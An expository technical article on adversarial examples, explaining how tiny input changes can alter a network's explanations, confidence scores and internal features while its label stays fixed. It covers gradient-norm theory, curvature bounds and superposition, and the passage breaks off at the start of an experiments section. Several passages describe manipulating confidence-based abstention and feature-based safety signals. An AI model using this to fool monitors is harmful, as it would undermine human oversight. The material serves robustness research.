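# How small input changes alter a neural network's explanations, confidence and internal features, not only its labels

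## Adversarial examples and the properties computed from a network

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a neural network's response to it changes greatly. In the standard case, an attacker adjusts the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a network that recognised the original gives the altered copy a wrong label. People also compute how confident a network is, which parts of the input mattered to its answer, or which human-readable features are active inside it, and they use these results when deciding whether to accept the answer. A small input change can alter these results too, even without changing the label.

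### Scores, labels and budgets

*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) defines a feedforward neural network as a function that alternates two operations. The first is an affine map, which multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights and adds a constant vector. The second applies an activation function to each entry of the result. A common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Each round of these two operations is a layer.

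A classifier takes an input x, a list of d numbers such as pixel brightnesses, and outputs f(x), a list of K scores, one for each class. A final step called softmax usually rescales the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, which users read as probabilities. The predicted label ŷ(x) is the class with the highest score. Two inputs with very different scores can share a label, so the label leaves out much of the information in the scores.

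The gradient with respect to the input is a list of d slopes, one for each input number. Each slope gives the rate at which a chosen output changes as that number increases and the others stay fixed. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the input gradient to decide how to change the pixels. Backpropagation computes both gradients.

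The altered input is x + δ, where x is the original input and δ is the change. The perturbation budget ε caps the size of δ, as measured by a chosen norm. The maximum norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single input number. The Euclidean norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of δ. The two norms can rank the same pair of changes differently. In a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, with each pixel between 0 (black) and 1 (white), shifting every pixel by 0.1 is a change of size 0.1 in the maximum norm and 2.8 in the Euclidean norm, while turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of size 1 in both. For text, researchers usually count how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the attacker replaces, inserts or deletes.

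### The discovery, 2013 and 2014

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) revealed the phenomenon in deep networks. The researchers searched for the shortest δ, in the Euclidean norm, that would make a network assign a label they chose. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it with a numerical optimiser that balanced the length of δ against the network's loss on the chosen label, while keeping every pixel in its valid range. The search succeeded for every image they tried in each network they studied. Photographs altered for AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, looked unchanged, but the network labelled all the displayed examples "ostrich".

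Two of their controls still matter. The network classified none of the adversarial digits correctly, but it still classified 51% of digits correctly after the addition of random noise about sixteen times as large as the adversarial change, which left them hardly readable to a person. They also trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the digit data. Adversarial examples built against one network, scaled up to a typical pixel change of 0.1, caused the other to misclassify 43% of digits, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

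A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single step. They computed the gradient of the training loss with respect to the input, kept only the sign of each entry, and multiplied by ε:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

Each pixel's value changes by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss. With ε = 0.25 on digits, a small network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The paper also justified setting the budget in the maximum norm. An 8-bit image discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to changes below that size.

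The two papers gave different explanations for adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues suspected that they lie in rare "pockets" scattered densely among ordinary inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues traced what happens as ε grows and found wide, continuous regions of error. They attributed these regions to networks behaving almost linearly, so that thousands of tiny input changes add up. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 survey by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, still listed the cause as an open research question.

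The digit classifiers in both papers are tiny by present standards, but researchers still pose the problem in the same way. The problem also persists. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) describes defence as an ongoing challenge because attacks keep improving.

### What else people compute

A derived property φ(x) is any quantity, other than the predicted label, computed from the network at the input x. It may be one number or a long vector.

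An attribution map is an explanation that gives each input feature a score for its importance to the prediction. The simplest version takes the gradient of the winning class's score S and divides each entry's magnitude by the total, so that the scores add up to one:

φ(x)ⱼ = |∂S/∂xⱼ| / Σᵢ |∂S/∂xᵢ|

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, imagine a doctor using a saliency map to choose where to take a biopsy after a network has labelled a tissue image malignant. If the map for a nearly identical image, also labelled malignant, highlights a different region, the doctor could biopsy the wrong place even though the label is correct. Influence functions, a related kind of explanation, score training examples instead of pixels by estimating how much each one contributed to the prediction.

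A confidence score ranks predictions by how likely they are to be right. The simplest is the softmax value of the predicted class. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) stress in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* that only the ordering matters. The score need not be a probability, or even lie between 0 and 1, as long as higher-scoring predictions are wrong less often.

The hidden representation h is the vector of activations that x produces at an inner layer. One such layer in AlexNet has 4,096 activations. Engineers often use the distance between two hidden representations to measure how alike two images look. Goodfellow and colleagues already doubted this practice because of adversarial examples.

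Single entries of h rarely have a clear meaning, which is why researchers train sparse autoencoders. Such a network rewrites h as a longer vector z in which most entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild h from z:

z = ReLU(W h + b),  ĥ = W′ z + b′

Each entry of z is a feature, which is active when the entry is above zero. People label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. One of the autoencoders that Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* has about 131,000 features.

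The input also affects how much energy and time a network needs to process it. Some hardware skips multiplications by zero, so an input that activates more units uses more energy. Some networks stop early on easy inputs, and a translation system runs its decoder more times when its output is longer. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), which studies networks that compute with discrete spikes, describes "sponge examples" as inputs built to maximise the energy used in a run while the predicted class stays the same.

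### One problem behind the experiments

Ghorbani and colleagues wrote down the problem for explanations, and the form carries over to any φ:

maximise D(φ(x), φ(x + δ)) over all δ
subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and ŷ(x + δ) = ŷ(x)

D measures how much the property has changed. For an attribution map, it might count how many of the thousand most important pixels have dropped out of the top thousand. An attacker can also choose a target and look for the δ that brings φ(x + δ) as close to it as possible.

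Ghorbani and colleagues take a small step in the direction that increases D, clip the result to stay within the budget, and repeat this 300 times. They then keep the altered image with the largest D among those that retained the original label. This procedure is not guaranteed to find the true maximum. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues point out that many older attacks on accuracy can be adapted to increase the resources a network uses to run by changing only their objective. Attackers who target confidence want to lower the score of correct predictions and raise that of incorrect ones, so they must know which predictions are correct.

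Not every experiment imposes all the conditions. Wiyatno and colleagues describe an attack on hidden representations that moves one image's activations towards those of another while limiting the pixel changes. It does not constrain the label. The language-model version by Li and colleagues limits the number of token edits and measures how many of the most active features change. It does not hold a label fixed either, and they separately examine how far the language model's own activations have moved. Whether a result bears on the claim that φ can change while the answer stays the same therefore depends on the constraint as well as the size of the change.

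### Fixed label and fixed outputs

Keeping the label the same is a weak requirement, because the network's confidence can still change a great deal. If the probability it gives to "malignant" falls from 0.98 to 0.51, the label stays the same, but a different explanation might be correct for the less confident prediction.

The stricter condition keeps the whole vector of outputs fixed. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, require f(x + δ) ≈ f(x). To enforce this, the attacker minimises the squared distance between the explanation and a target explanation, plus a penalty equal to γ times the squared change in the outputs. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) states the condition for the softmax values, which is slightly looser than fixing the raw scores because adding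 the same constant to every score leaves softmax unchanged.

The outputs in such experiments stay only approximately fixed, so a theory that assumes exact equality does not fully describe them. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) extends the earlier analysis to small but non-zero output changes.

An attack that changes the explanation while keeping the outputs fixed is much better evidence that the explanation has changed independently of the prediction than an attack that also changes the outputs. Even then, the new explanation may reflect a real difference in the network's behavior, because a gradient-based attribution map depends on how the network behaves around the input, and two inputs with equal outputs can have different gradients.

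The stricter condition, which holds every output fixed, rules out attacks on some properties. The softmax confidence score is itself an output, so it cannot change under that condition. Attacks on confidence can therefore hold only the label fixed, and they work by changing the output scores without changing which class scores highest.

### From a property to a safety signal

A safety signal is a derived property that people or software use to decide whether a system's behaviour is acceptable. The simplest rule accepts a case if φ(x) is above a threshold θ, or below θ if high values mean danger. When φ is a vector, the rule uses a single number computed from it, such as the activation of one feature.

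Galil and El-Yaniv describe a system that answers when its confidence score exceeds a threshold θ, and otherwise abstains or consults an expert. Coverage is the share of inputs it accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those. In their example, an image classifier is about 95% accurate overall, but 99.5% accurate on the 80% of images it is most confident about. A lender could use the same rule to approve only the applicants it is surest about. An attacker who reorders the confidence scores can fill that group with defaulters without changing the model's overall accuracy, which the lender may well be monitoring.

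When a decision depends on whether a property φ is above or below a threshold θ, a small change in φ can reverse the decision if φ starts just below θ, while a large change that doesn't cross θ has no effect on it. Large average changes in an explanation or a feature vector therefore do not necessarily cause wrong decisions, and a study that reports only these averages has not shown how many decisions changed.

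### Attackers, averages and proofs

A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute its gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. Galil and El-Yaniv's black-box attacker can query only predicted labels, so it computes gradients on a set of other networks and relies on the resulting input change also working on the target network. Wiyatno and colleagues consider black-box access more realistic, but recommend white-box tests because they come closer to the worst case.

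Worst-case error is the largest damage that any δ within the budget can do. Average-case error is the damage from a typical δ, such as random noise. The gap can be enormous, as the 2013 figures of 51% and 0% show, because random pushes mostly cancel out. So Ghorbani and colleagues run a baseline in which each pixel moves up or down by ε at random. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) found that some explanations varied considerably even under mild random noise, while the class probability barely changed. Which error matters depends on who supplies the inputs. Average-case error is a fair guide for ordinary measurement noise, but a poor one when someone gains from manipulating the signal.

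Theory can identify what makes a property easy to change, such as steep gradients or sharp curvature, and how the danger grows with the number of inputs, but its conclusions depend on its simplifying assumptions. Controlled experiments can show that a damaging change exists for a particular network, with a baseline for comparison. A successful attack shows that the worst case is at least as bad as the damage it caused. A failed attack is much weaker evidence of safety, because a better attack may succeed. Wiyatno and colleagues recount that better attacks defeated several defences accepted at a leading 2018 conference shortly after the acceptance decisions.

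Tests on language models are closer to the systems that people now want to monitor, but it is less clear how to limit the size of an input change in text. Li and colleagues assume that the number of edited tokens tracks the change in meaning. This is reasonable for most edits, but replacing "now" with "not" is a single edit that can reverse the meaning of a sentence, in which case the features ought to change.

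Only a proof covers every δ within the budget, including those that no attack has tried. Szegedy and colleagues already had the basic idea for such a proof. If each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most some factor, the whole network can stretch it by at most the product of those factors, and a small enough product rules out adversarial examples. A large product doesn't show whether any exist. Szegedy and colleagues computed bounds for AlexNet's eight weighted layers that range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 793,000.

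## Theory: how far a small input change can move a property

An attack finds one damaging input change at a time. If a property φ is differentiable, its gradient gives an estimate of the most that any input change within a small size limit can move φ, without a search.

### The reach of a per-pixel budget

Suppose that φ is a single number, such as the activation of one hidden unit. Write ∇φ for its gradient with respect to the input, the list of slopes ∂φ/∂xⱼ. A small change δ moves φ by approximately

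∇φ · δ = Σⱼ (∂φ/∂xⱼ) δⱼ

The budget lets each δⱼ take any value from −ε to ε, and the choice for one pixel does not restrict the choice for another. The attacker therefore does best by moving every pixel by the full ε in the direction of its slope's sign, as in the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. Each term in the sum then equals ε times the magnitude of a slope:

largest change in φ ≈ ε · Σⱼ |∂φ/∂xⱼ| = ε ‖∇φ‖₁

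The sum of magnitudes, ‖∇φ‖₁, is the 1-norm of the gradient. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, derived this result for the training loss, along with matching formulas for other budgets. For example, if the budget caps the Euclidean length of δ, the largest change is ε times the Euclidean length of the gradient. The same argument applies to any differentiable property φ, not only a loss. For a vector, such as a whole hidden representation, the attacker can pick a direction and apply the formula to movement along it.

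A 224×224 colour image with three channels has d = 150,528 input numbers. Suppose φ is exactly linear and its slopes have an average magnitude of 0.001. Changing one input number from 0 to 1 would then typically move φ by 0.001. Changing every input number by 1/255, the smallest step in an 8-bit image, can move φ by 150,528 × 0.001 / 255, or about 0.59.

Random changes move φ far less, because most of the terms cancel. If each pixel moves up or down by ε at random, the root-mean-square change in φ is ε‖∇φ‖₂. When the slopes resemble independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation s, the 1-norm of ∇φ is about 0.80 · d · s and the Euclidean norm is about √d · s. With d = 150,528, the best change therefore moves φ about 0.80 × √150,528 ≈ 310 times as far as typical random signs. In the example above, the best change moves φ by 0.59, and typical random signs move it by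 0.0019. The ratio would be 388 if all the slopes had the same magnitude, and 1 if only one pixel affected φ.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, measured this gap for labels. They attacked two standard image classifiers and found an adversarial example for 94% of the images with ResNet50 and 97% with VGG19. For each of these images they tried 2,000 random changes, up to ten times as long as the successful attack. The random changes altered the label for only 2.5% of the images with ResNet50 and 1.4% with VGG19. They also proved that if the boundary between two classes is locally flat, the chance that a random change crosses it shrinks exponentially as d grows.

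A flat boundary does not explain all of their results. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images with 3,072 input numbers each, random changes ten times the length of the attack changed the label for about 41% of the attackable images in a typical two-class problem. If the boundary were flat, a random change of that length would cover only about 18% of the distance to it, and 2,000 attempts would almost never cross it. Either the boundaries curve or the attacks did not find the shortest way across.

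The formula is also an approximation, because slopes change as the input moves. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested how much this matters for the loss, using pixel changes of up to 0.5% of the brightness range. They trained some networks on adversarial examples built in many small steps and others with a simple penalty on the size of the gradient. Both methods gave almost the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability, which suggests that slopes account for most of the damage from changes of this size. They did not test this for explanations or hidden units.

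### Gradient size and image size

Whether the reach grows with the number of pixels depends on how quickly the individual slopes shrink. Engineers usually draw a unit's initial weights with a variance inversely proportional to its number of inputs, so that signals keep roughly the same size from layer to layer. A unit connected to d pixels then has weights of typical size 1/√d, and the sum of their magnitudes is proportional to √d.

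Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same √d growth holds for the output scores of a wide class of deep ReLU networks before training, almost regardless of how their layers connect. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth in proportion to d because they did not account for the shrinking weights. Cutting one of these networks off at a hidden layer leaves another network of the same kind, so before training the reach on the input to a hidden unit's activation function also grows as √d.

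To see whether training removes the effect, the researchers enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained a separate network for each size. The 1-norm of the loss gradient still grew in proportion to √d, an eightfold increase from the smallest images to the largest, while accuracy stayed the same. A network that averaged each block of copied pixels would have shown no growth, so the growth came from the networks, not the images. Stronger adversarial training reduced the growth and eventually removed it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall.

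### Holding the outputs fixed

An attacker who wants to change φ without changing the network's K output scores has fewer directions to choose from. Let J be the Jacobian, the K × d matrix whose rows are the gradients of the outputs. To first order, an input change δ leaves the outputs fixed when Jδ = 0.

Now take any list λ of K numbers. If Jδ = 0, subtracting Jᵀλ from ∇φ does not affect the change in φ:

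∇φ · δ = (∇φ − Jᵀλ) · δ ≤ ε ‖∇φ − Jᵀλ‖₁

Every choice of λ gives a ceiling on what the attacker can achieve. A standard duality theorem in linear programming guarantees that some permitted δ attains the lowest of these ceilings:

largest change with outputs fixed ≈ ε · min over λ of ‖∇φ − Jᵀλ‖₁

The attacker can therefore exploit only the part of the property's gradient that no weighted combination of the outputs' gradients can cancel.

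If a property's gradient is random and unrelated to those of the outputs, the constraint barely limits how far the property can move. With K = 1,000 classes, the minimisation can adjust only 1,000 numbers to cancel 150,528 slopes, so it reduces the 1-norm by about half a per cent. The best change still moves φ about 308 times as far as a change with typical random signs does.

The formula correctly gives zero for softmax confidence and any other score that depends only on the outputs. The gradient of such a score is a weighted combination of the rows of J, so the right choice of λ cancels it.

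Some hidden representations are almost as constrained. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, point out that the classifier ResNet-18 computes 1,000 class scores from only 512 activations. If the columns of the final weight matrix are linearly independent, two inputs with identical scores must also have identical activations at that layer. Llama 3 8B, a language model, similarly computes scores for more than 128,000 tokens from 4,096 activations. AlexNet computes only 1,000 scores from 4,096 activations, so at least 3,096 independent directions in its last hidden layer have no effect on the output. Earlier layers of all these networks may be less constrained. Attackers who keep the outputs only approximately fixed can also move the activations in directions that only weakly affect the scores.

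If the top class leads by a clear margin, requiring only that the label stay the same does not reduce how far a small input change can move a property. The requirement starts to matter when the allowed change is large enough to close the gap between the top two scores.

### When the property is an explanation

A simple attribution map consists of slopes, so the rate at which it changes depends on second derivatives. These form the Hessian H, a table with d rows and d columns in which the entry Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which the slope for pixel i changes as pixel j changes. If S is the score of the winning class, then

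∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ Hδ

Ghorbani and colleagues used this approximation to explain why attribution maps are fragile. In a linear model, S = w·x, the gradient is w at every input, so the Hessian is zero and no input change can affect the map, even though a small change may easily flip the label. Fragile explanations therefore require some non-linearity in the model.

They then considered the simplest non-linear model, a single unit S = g(w·x) with a smooth function g. A small change δ alters the slope for each feature by the relative amount

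(w·δ) · g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

If the attacker chooses δ = ε · sign(w), then w·δ equals ε‖w‖₁. For a fixed Euclidean length of w, this can grow as √d. Ghorbani and colleagues conclude that a high-dimensional input makes the explanation easy to change.

The one-unit model does not support that conclusion for the maps they attack. The relative change in the gradient is the same for every feature, so the gradient changes length but not direction. Their attribution map divides each magnitude by the sum of the magnitudes, so the common factor cancels. The normalised map is therefore |wⱼ| / ‖w‖₁ for every input where the gradient is not zero.

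A normalised map can be fragile only if the network has at least two units that respond to different combinations of pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues analyse such a network in an appendix. Its score is S = Σⱼ vⱼ g(wⱼ·x), so its gradient is a sum of the weight vectors wⱼ, each multiplied by vⱼ g′(wⱼ·x). An input change that moves one unit onto a steeper part of g gives that unit's weight vector a larger share of the sum, which changes the normalised map. When the weight vectors are perpendicular, the input change that alters the gradient fastest points along only one of them, whereas the change that raises the score fastest combines those of all the active units. An attacker can therefore alter the explanation with a change that is far from the best one for altering the prediction.

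ReLU networks pose a further problem for the Hessian argument. They consist of flat pieces joined at kinks, so the Hessian is zero inside each piece and undefined at the joins. The first-order estimate predicts no change in the map at all, yet the map can jump when the input crosses a kink. The function

S(x) = max(x₁, x₂)

is enough to show this, and a ReLU network can compute it exactly as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At the input (1.01, 1.00) the output is 1.01 and only x₁ affects it, so the attribution map is (1, 0). At (1.00, 1.01) the output is again 1.01, but the map is (0, 1). Each input number has moved by 0.01 and the explanation has reversed completely. The same reversal happens between (1 + t, 1) and (1, 1 + t) for any positive t, however small.

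Both maps are correct, since small changes in x₂ have no effect on the output near (1.01, 1.00). Ghorbani and colleagues also attribute the fragility of saliency maps to the network and not to the method. Averaging gradients does not always help. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the actual input, then multiplies each component by the change in that feature. With a reference of (0, 0), it gives (1.01, 0) at (1.01, 1.00) and (0, 1.01) at the other point.

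### Curvature and the limits on an explanation

All inputs that share a given output value form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it at every point. Dombrowski and colleagues used this to describe attacks on explanations geometrically. An attacker who keeps the output fixed moves along the surface, and the explanation changes direction as the surface bends. For max(x₁, x₂) = 1.01, the surface consists of two straight edges that meet at (1.01, 1.01), where the gradient turns through 90 degrees.

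Their Theorem 1 puts a ceiling on the change. It applies to networks that replace ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation:

softplus(z) = (1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βz))

A larger β brings the curve closer to ReLU's sharp kink. Let n(x) be the gradient divided by its own length, and let p and q be two nearby points on the same surface. If the gradient does not become too small in the region, then

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λmax| · L ≤ β · C · L

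Here L is the length of the shortest path from p to q along the surface, λmax is the strongest curvature in the region, and C depends on the network's weights. The path along the surface can be much longer than the straight line between the two inputs. In the max example, the path is 0.02 long and the straight line is 0.014.

Replacing ReLU with softplus in the max function shows how β affects both the explanation and the ceiling. The strongest curvature is then about 0.71β. At the same two inputs the formulas give these values:

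| β | Map at (1.01, 1.00) | Map at (1.00, 1.01) | Change in n | Ceiling from curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5025, 0.4975) | (0.4975, 0.5025) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) | 0.84 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | (0.99995, 0.00005) | (0.00005, 0.99995) | 1.41 | more than 10 |

With β = 1 the bound is almost exact. With β = 1,000 it is useless, because it exceeds 2, the largest possible distance between two vectors of length one. Because the bound grows with β, researchers have tried smoother activation functions as a defence.

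The theorem limits how far an explanation can move but does not guarantee that it moves. |λmax| is the largest curvature anywhere in the region, and strong curvature in one direction does no harm if the attacker's path follows another. The paper's title attributes the manipulation of explanations to geometry. The theorem supports this only in the sense that low curvature would have prevented the manipulation. The evidence that real networks curve enough to allow it is that the attacks succeeded.

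*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* replaces the surface with any path between the two inputs, so the output may change along it. If the Hessian's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, never exceeds H*, the gradient changes by at most H* times the length of the path. For the 224×224 image with every pixel free to move by 1/255, the straight path can be as long as 388/255, or about 1.5. The bound then guarantees that the gradient changes by less than 0.1 only if H* is below about 0.066. The paper also bounds H* using the layers' weights and the smoothness of the activation function. That bound multiplies norms across layers, so it can become very large in a deep network, like the product that Szegedy and colleagues computed for AlexNet.

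### Is every differentiable property fragile?

Some differentiable properties of a large image are hard to manipulate, despite the factor of 310. One is mean brightness, φ(x) = (x₁ + … + x_d)/d, which a network can compute with one linear unit whose weights all equal 1/d. The slopes add up to 1, so no change within the budget can move mean brightness by more than ε, however many pixels the image has. With ε = 1/255, an attacker can make the image at most one brightness step lighter or darker.

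The best change to mean brightness still beats random signs by a factor of 388, since all the slopes are equal. But random signs move mean brightness by only about ε/388, so the best change moves it by only about ε, which is small. The comparison with random noise thus measures how much an attacker gains by choosing the signs well, not whether the property is fragile. A unit with random weights of standard deviation 1/√d has almost the same ratio, but a well-chosen change can move it by about 310ε.

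The formula applies to any differentiable property, but the slopes of such a property can be arbitrarily small. The claim of general fragility therefore also requires the network between the input and the property to be steep. The size of the gradient alone can't show this, because multiplying φ by 1,000 makes every slope 1,000 times larger without making any decision less reliable. A sensible test compares the reach, ε‖∇φ‖₁, with a distance that matters to the user. If a system acts when φ crosses a threshold θ, an attacker can expect to reverse the decision when the reach exceeds |φ(x) − θ|.

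### Steepness before training

One group of theorems traces steepness to random weights in high dimensions. If f(x) = w·x is a linear function of d inputs and w points in a random direction, w is almost perpendicular to x. The value f(x) is then typically about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d, while the gradient has length ‖w‖. The distance from x to the nearest point where f changes sign is the size of the value divided by the gradient's length, or about ‖x‖/√d. For an image with a root-mean-square brightness of 0.5, that is a Euclidean distance of 0.5. Spread evenly over 150,528 input numbers, it changes each by about 0.0013, a third of one 8-bit brightness step.

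*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) extended this argument to random ReLU networks whose layers become narrower from input to output. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) showed that one step along the gradient is enough to find an adversarial example for a broad class of two-layer networks. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) covered networks of any fixed depth with a wide range of layer widths. It showed that such a network is very close to linear around a typical input, in that its gradient barely changes over a distance greater than the one needed to reverse the sign of the output.

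Later papers removed other restrictions. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, allow any width and many activation functions, and their proof does not rely on near-linearity. Convolutional networks apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. For these networks, *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proved that adversarial examples exist when the first layer is random, whatever layered network follows it. The result requires activation functions with a particular symmetry, and it gives neither the shortest distance to an adversarial example nor a method for finding one. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, give both for random convolutional networks of fixed depth. They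 show that a single gradient step of length about ‖x‖/√d reverses the output with probability at least 0.95. Their proof covers smooth activation functions but not ReLU.

These results carry over to hidden units, since cutting off a random network at an inner layer leaves a smaller random network. The consequence for explanations is different, though Bartlett and colleagues do not discuss it. If the gradient barely changes over the distance that reverses the output, a gradient-based map barely changes either, so the random ReLU networks they study should have fragile labels and stable explanations. Ghorbani and colleagues found that maps in trained networks change easily while the label stays the same. Near-linearity can explain steep outputs but not these fragile maps, which require a gradient that changes quickly.

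Even random networks are not always steep. Bartlett and colleagues proved that a random ReLU network computes an almost constant function if its depth grows fast enough with the number of inputs, so it has no adversarial examples.

The theorems also provide little information about trained networks, whose weights are no longer random. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (2022) partly addresses this. It proves that networks remain vulnerable, whatever the training algorithm, if their weights stay so close to their starting values that the network behaves like a linear approximation around them. The result does not cover networks that learn new internal features, and Bartlett and colleagues list the behaviour of such networks as an open question. Experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that some of the initial steepness remains after training. As training continued,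 the loss gradient shrank on the training images but grew on test images, and the gap widened as √d. They suggest that a network may fall back towards its initial gradients away from its training examples.

### Steepness from fitting the data

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, attribute steepness to fitting noisy labels with too few parameters. Suppose a model with p parameters trains on n examples, each with d input numbers scaled to have a total length of about one. If the labels contain some randomness and the model fits them more closely than that randomness should permit, then, under assumptions about the data and the model, its Lipschitz constant must be at least about

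√(nd / p)

The Lipschitz constant is the fastest rate at which a model's output changes between any two inputs. A model can fit n labels with roughly n parameters, but it needs roughly n × d to fit them smoothly, where d is the number of input dimensions. For 60,000 digit images of 784 pixels, n × d is about 47 million. Ignoring the constants in the theorem, a model with 470,000 parameters would have a Lipschitz constant on the order of 10.

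Unlike the random-network theorems, this law applies to trained networks, whatever the training method. But it gives less detail than those theorems, because it guarantees a steep slope somewhere without showing where it is or how many ordinary inputs lie nearby. More parameters make a smooth fit possible but do not ensure that training finds one.

The law also constrains the sensitivity of a network's layers only jointly. Because the stretching factors of successive layers multiply, a steep network needs a hidden representation that responds sharply to the input, later layers that respond sharply to the representation, or both. A network could in principle have stable hidden representations and a very sensitive final layer. The law applies separately to a probe trained on hidden representations if the probe fits noisy labels too closely.

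Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that adversarial examples arise from patterns in the data that help predict an image's class but that people do not notice. They argue that small pixel changes can reverse some of these patterns. Training only for accuracy encourages a network to use them. In their main experiment, they altered each training image so that a network gave it a wrong label, then trained a new network on the altered images with those wrong labels. Nearly all of the labels looked wrong to people, but the new network still classified ordinary test images far better than chance, so the alterations must have carried useful information about the classes.

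On this account, an attack that adds the hidden pattern for "cat" to a picture of a dog should activate internal features that respond to that pattern, and this response would be correct because the altered image does contain the pattern. The account also explains why attacks transfer between networks trained on similar data, since those networks learn similar patterns. It makes no specific prediction about how an explanation changes while the outputs stay fixed.

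### Interference between features

The remaining account concerns how networks store features. Many researchers think that networks store more features than a layer has activations by giving each feature its own direction in the layer and letting the directions overlap slightly. This arrangement, called superposition, works on ordinary inputs because only a few features are active at a time.

Stevinson and colleagues write the hidden representation as a sum of feature directions v₁, v₂, …, each multiplied by that feature's activation a₁, a₂, …. With directions of length one, the value that a later layer reads for feature j is

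vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i other than j

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. Suppose 1,000 other features each have an overlap of 0.05 with feature j. If an attacker activates each of them by 0.05 with matching signs, the features together add 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2.5 to the reading. With random signs, the typical total would be about 0.08. The arithmetic is the same as for the per-pixel budget, with features in place of pixels. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that the errors can build up because false activations in one layer become inputs to the next.

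Superposition makes the most direct prediction about internal quantities, which is that a feature can appear active even though nothing in the input that normally activates it has changed. Gorton and Lewis use superposition to reinterpret the mislabelled-data experiment, suggesting that the alterations carry interfering combinations of useful features. For someone monitoring an internal feature, the reading may reflect a real pattern in the altered input under the data-based account of Ilyas and colleagues, but it can be a false alarm under superposition.

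To test the idea, Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. When the features were made rarer, the networks stored more of them in superposition and generally became more vulnerable, although vulnerability dipped when features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition. Changing how rare the features are also changes the test inputs, which complicates the comparison, but they expect this to hide part of the effect rather than create it.

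Their evidence from a realistic network is weaker. They had no way to control superposition in the image classifier ResNet18, so they compared versions with different amounts of adversarial training. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the hidden representations of the more robust versions more accurately, which the researchers take as a sign of less superposition. They know of no other explanation, but robust networks may concentrate their activations in fewer directions, which would make reconstruction easier however much the features overlap.

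Stevinson and colleagues derived the best attack on a small linear network with a narrow middle layer. The attack changes each input number in proportion to the overlap between its feature and the difference between the two class directions. Attacks found by following gradients matched this prediction closely, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and random changes score about 0. But in a linear network, the predicted attack is the gradient of the difference between two scores, so a gradient-based attack would match it with or without superposition. An earlier version of the paper includes a more informative control, in which the network had enough room to store every class in a perpendicular direction. There, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, and the only way to change the label was to change the true answer.

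A network can be fragile without superposition, though. The earlier version also describes a network that adds two whole numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number. It represents the numbers as waves of certain frequencies, stored in perpendicular directions, so there is no superposition. Adding small waves of the same frequencies to the input still made it fail. On one test sum, an attack built this way by hand, without gradients, needed a change only about 1.3 times as large as the best gradient-based attack did.

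## Experiments on explanations

The theory gives the conditions under which an explanation can change while the prediction stays the same. Ghorbani and colleagues measured how easily this happens in trained networks, for three kinds of attribution map and for influence functions.

### How the four explanations work

The simple gradient map, defined earlier, gives each pixel its share of the total slope. It fails when a score has levelled off. Suppose a network computes

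S(x) = min(x₁ + x₂, 1)

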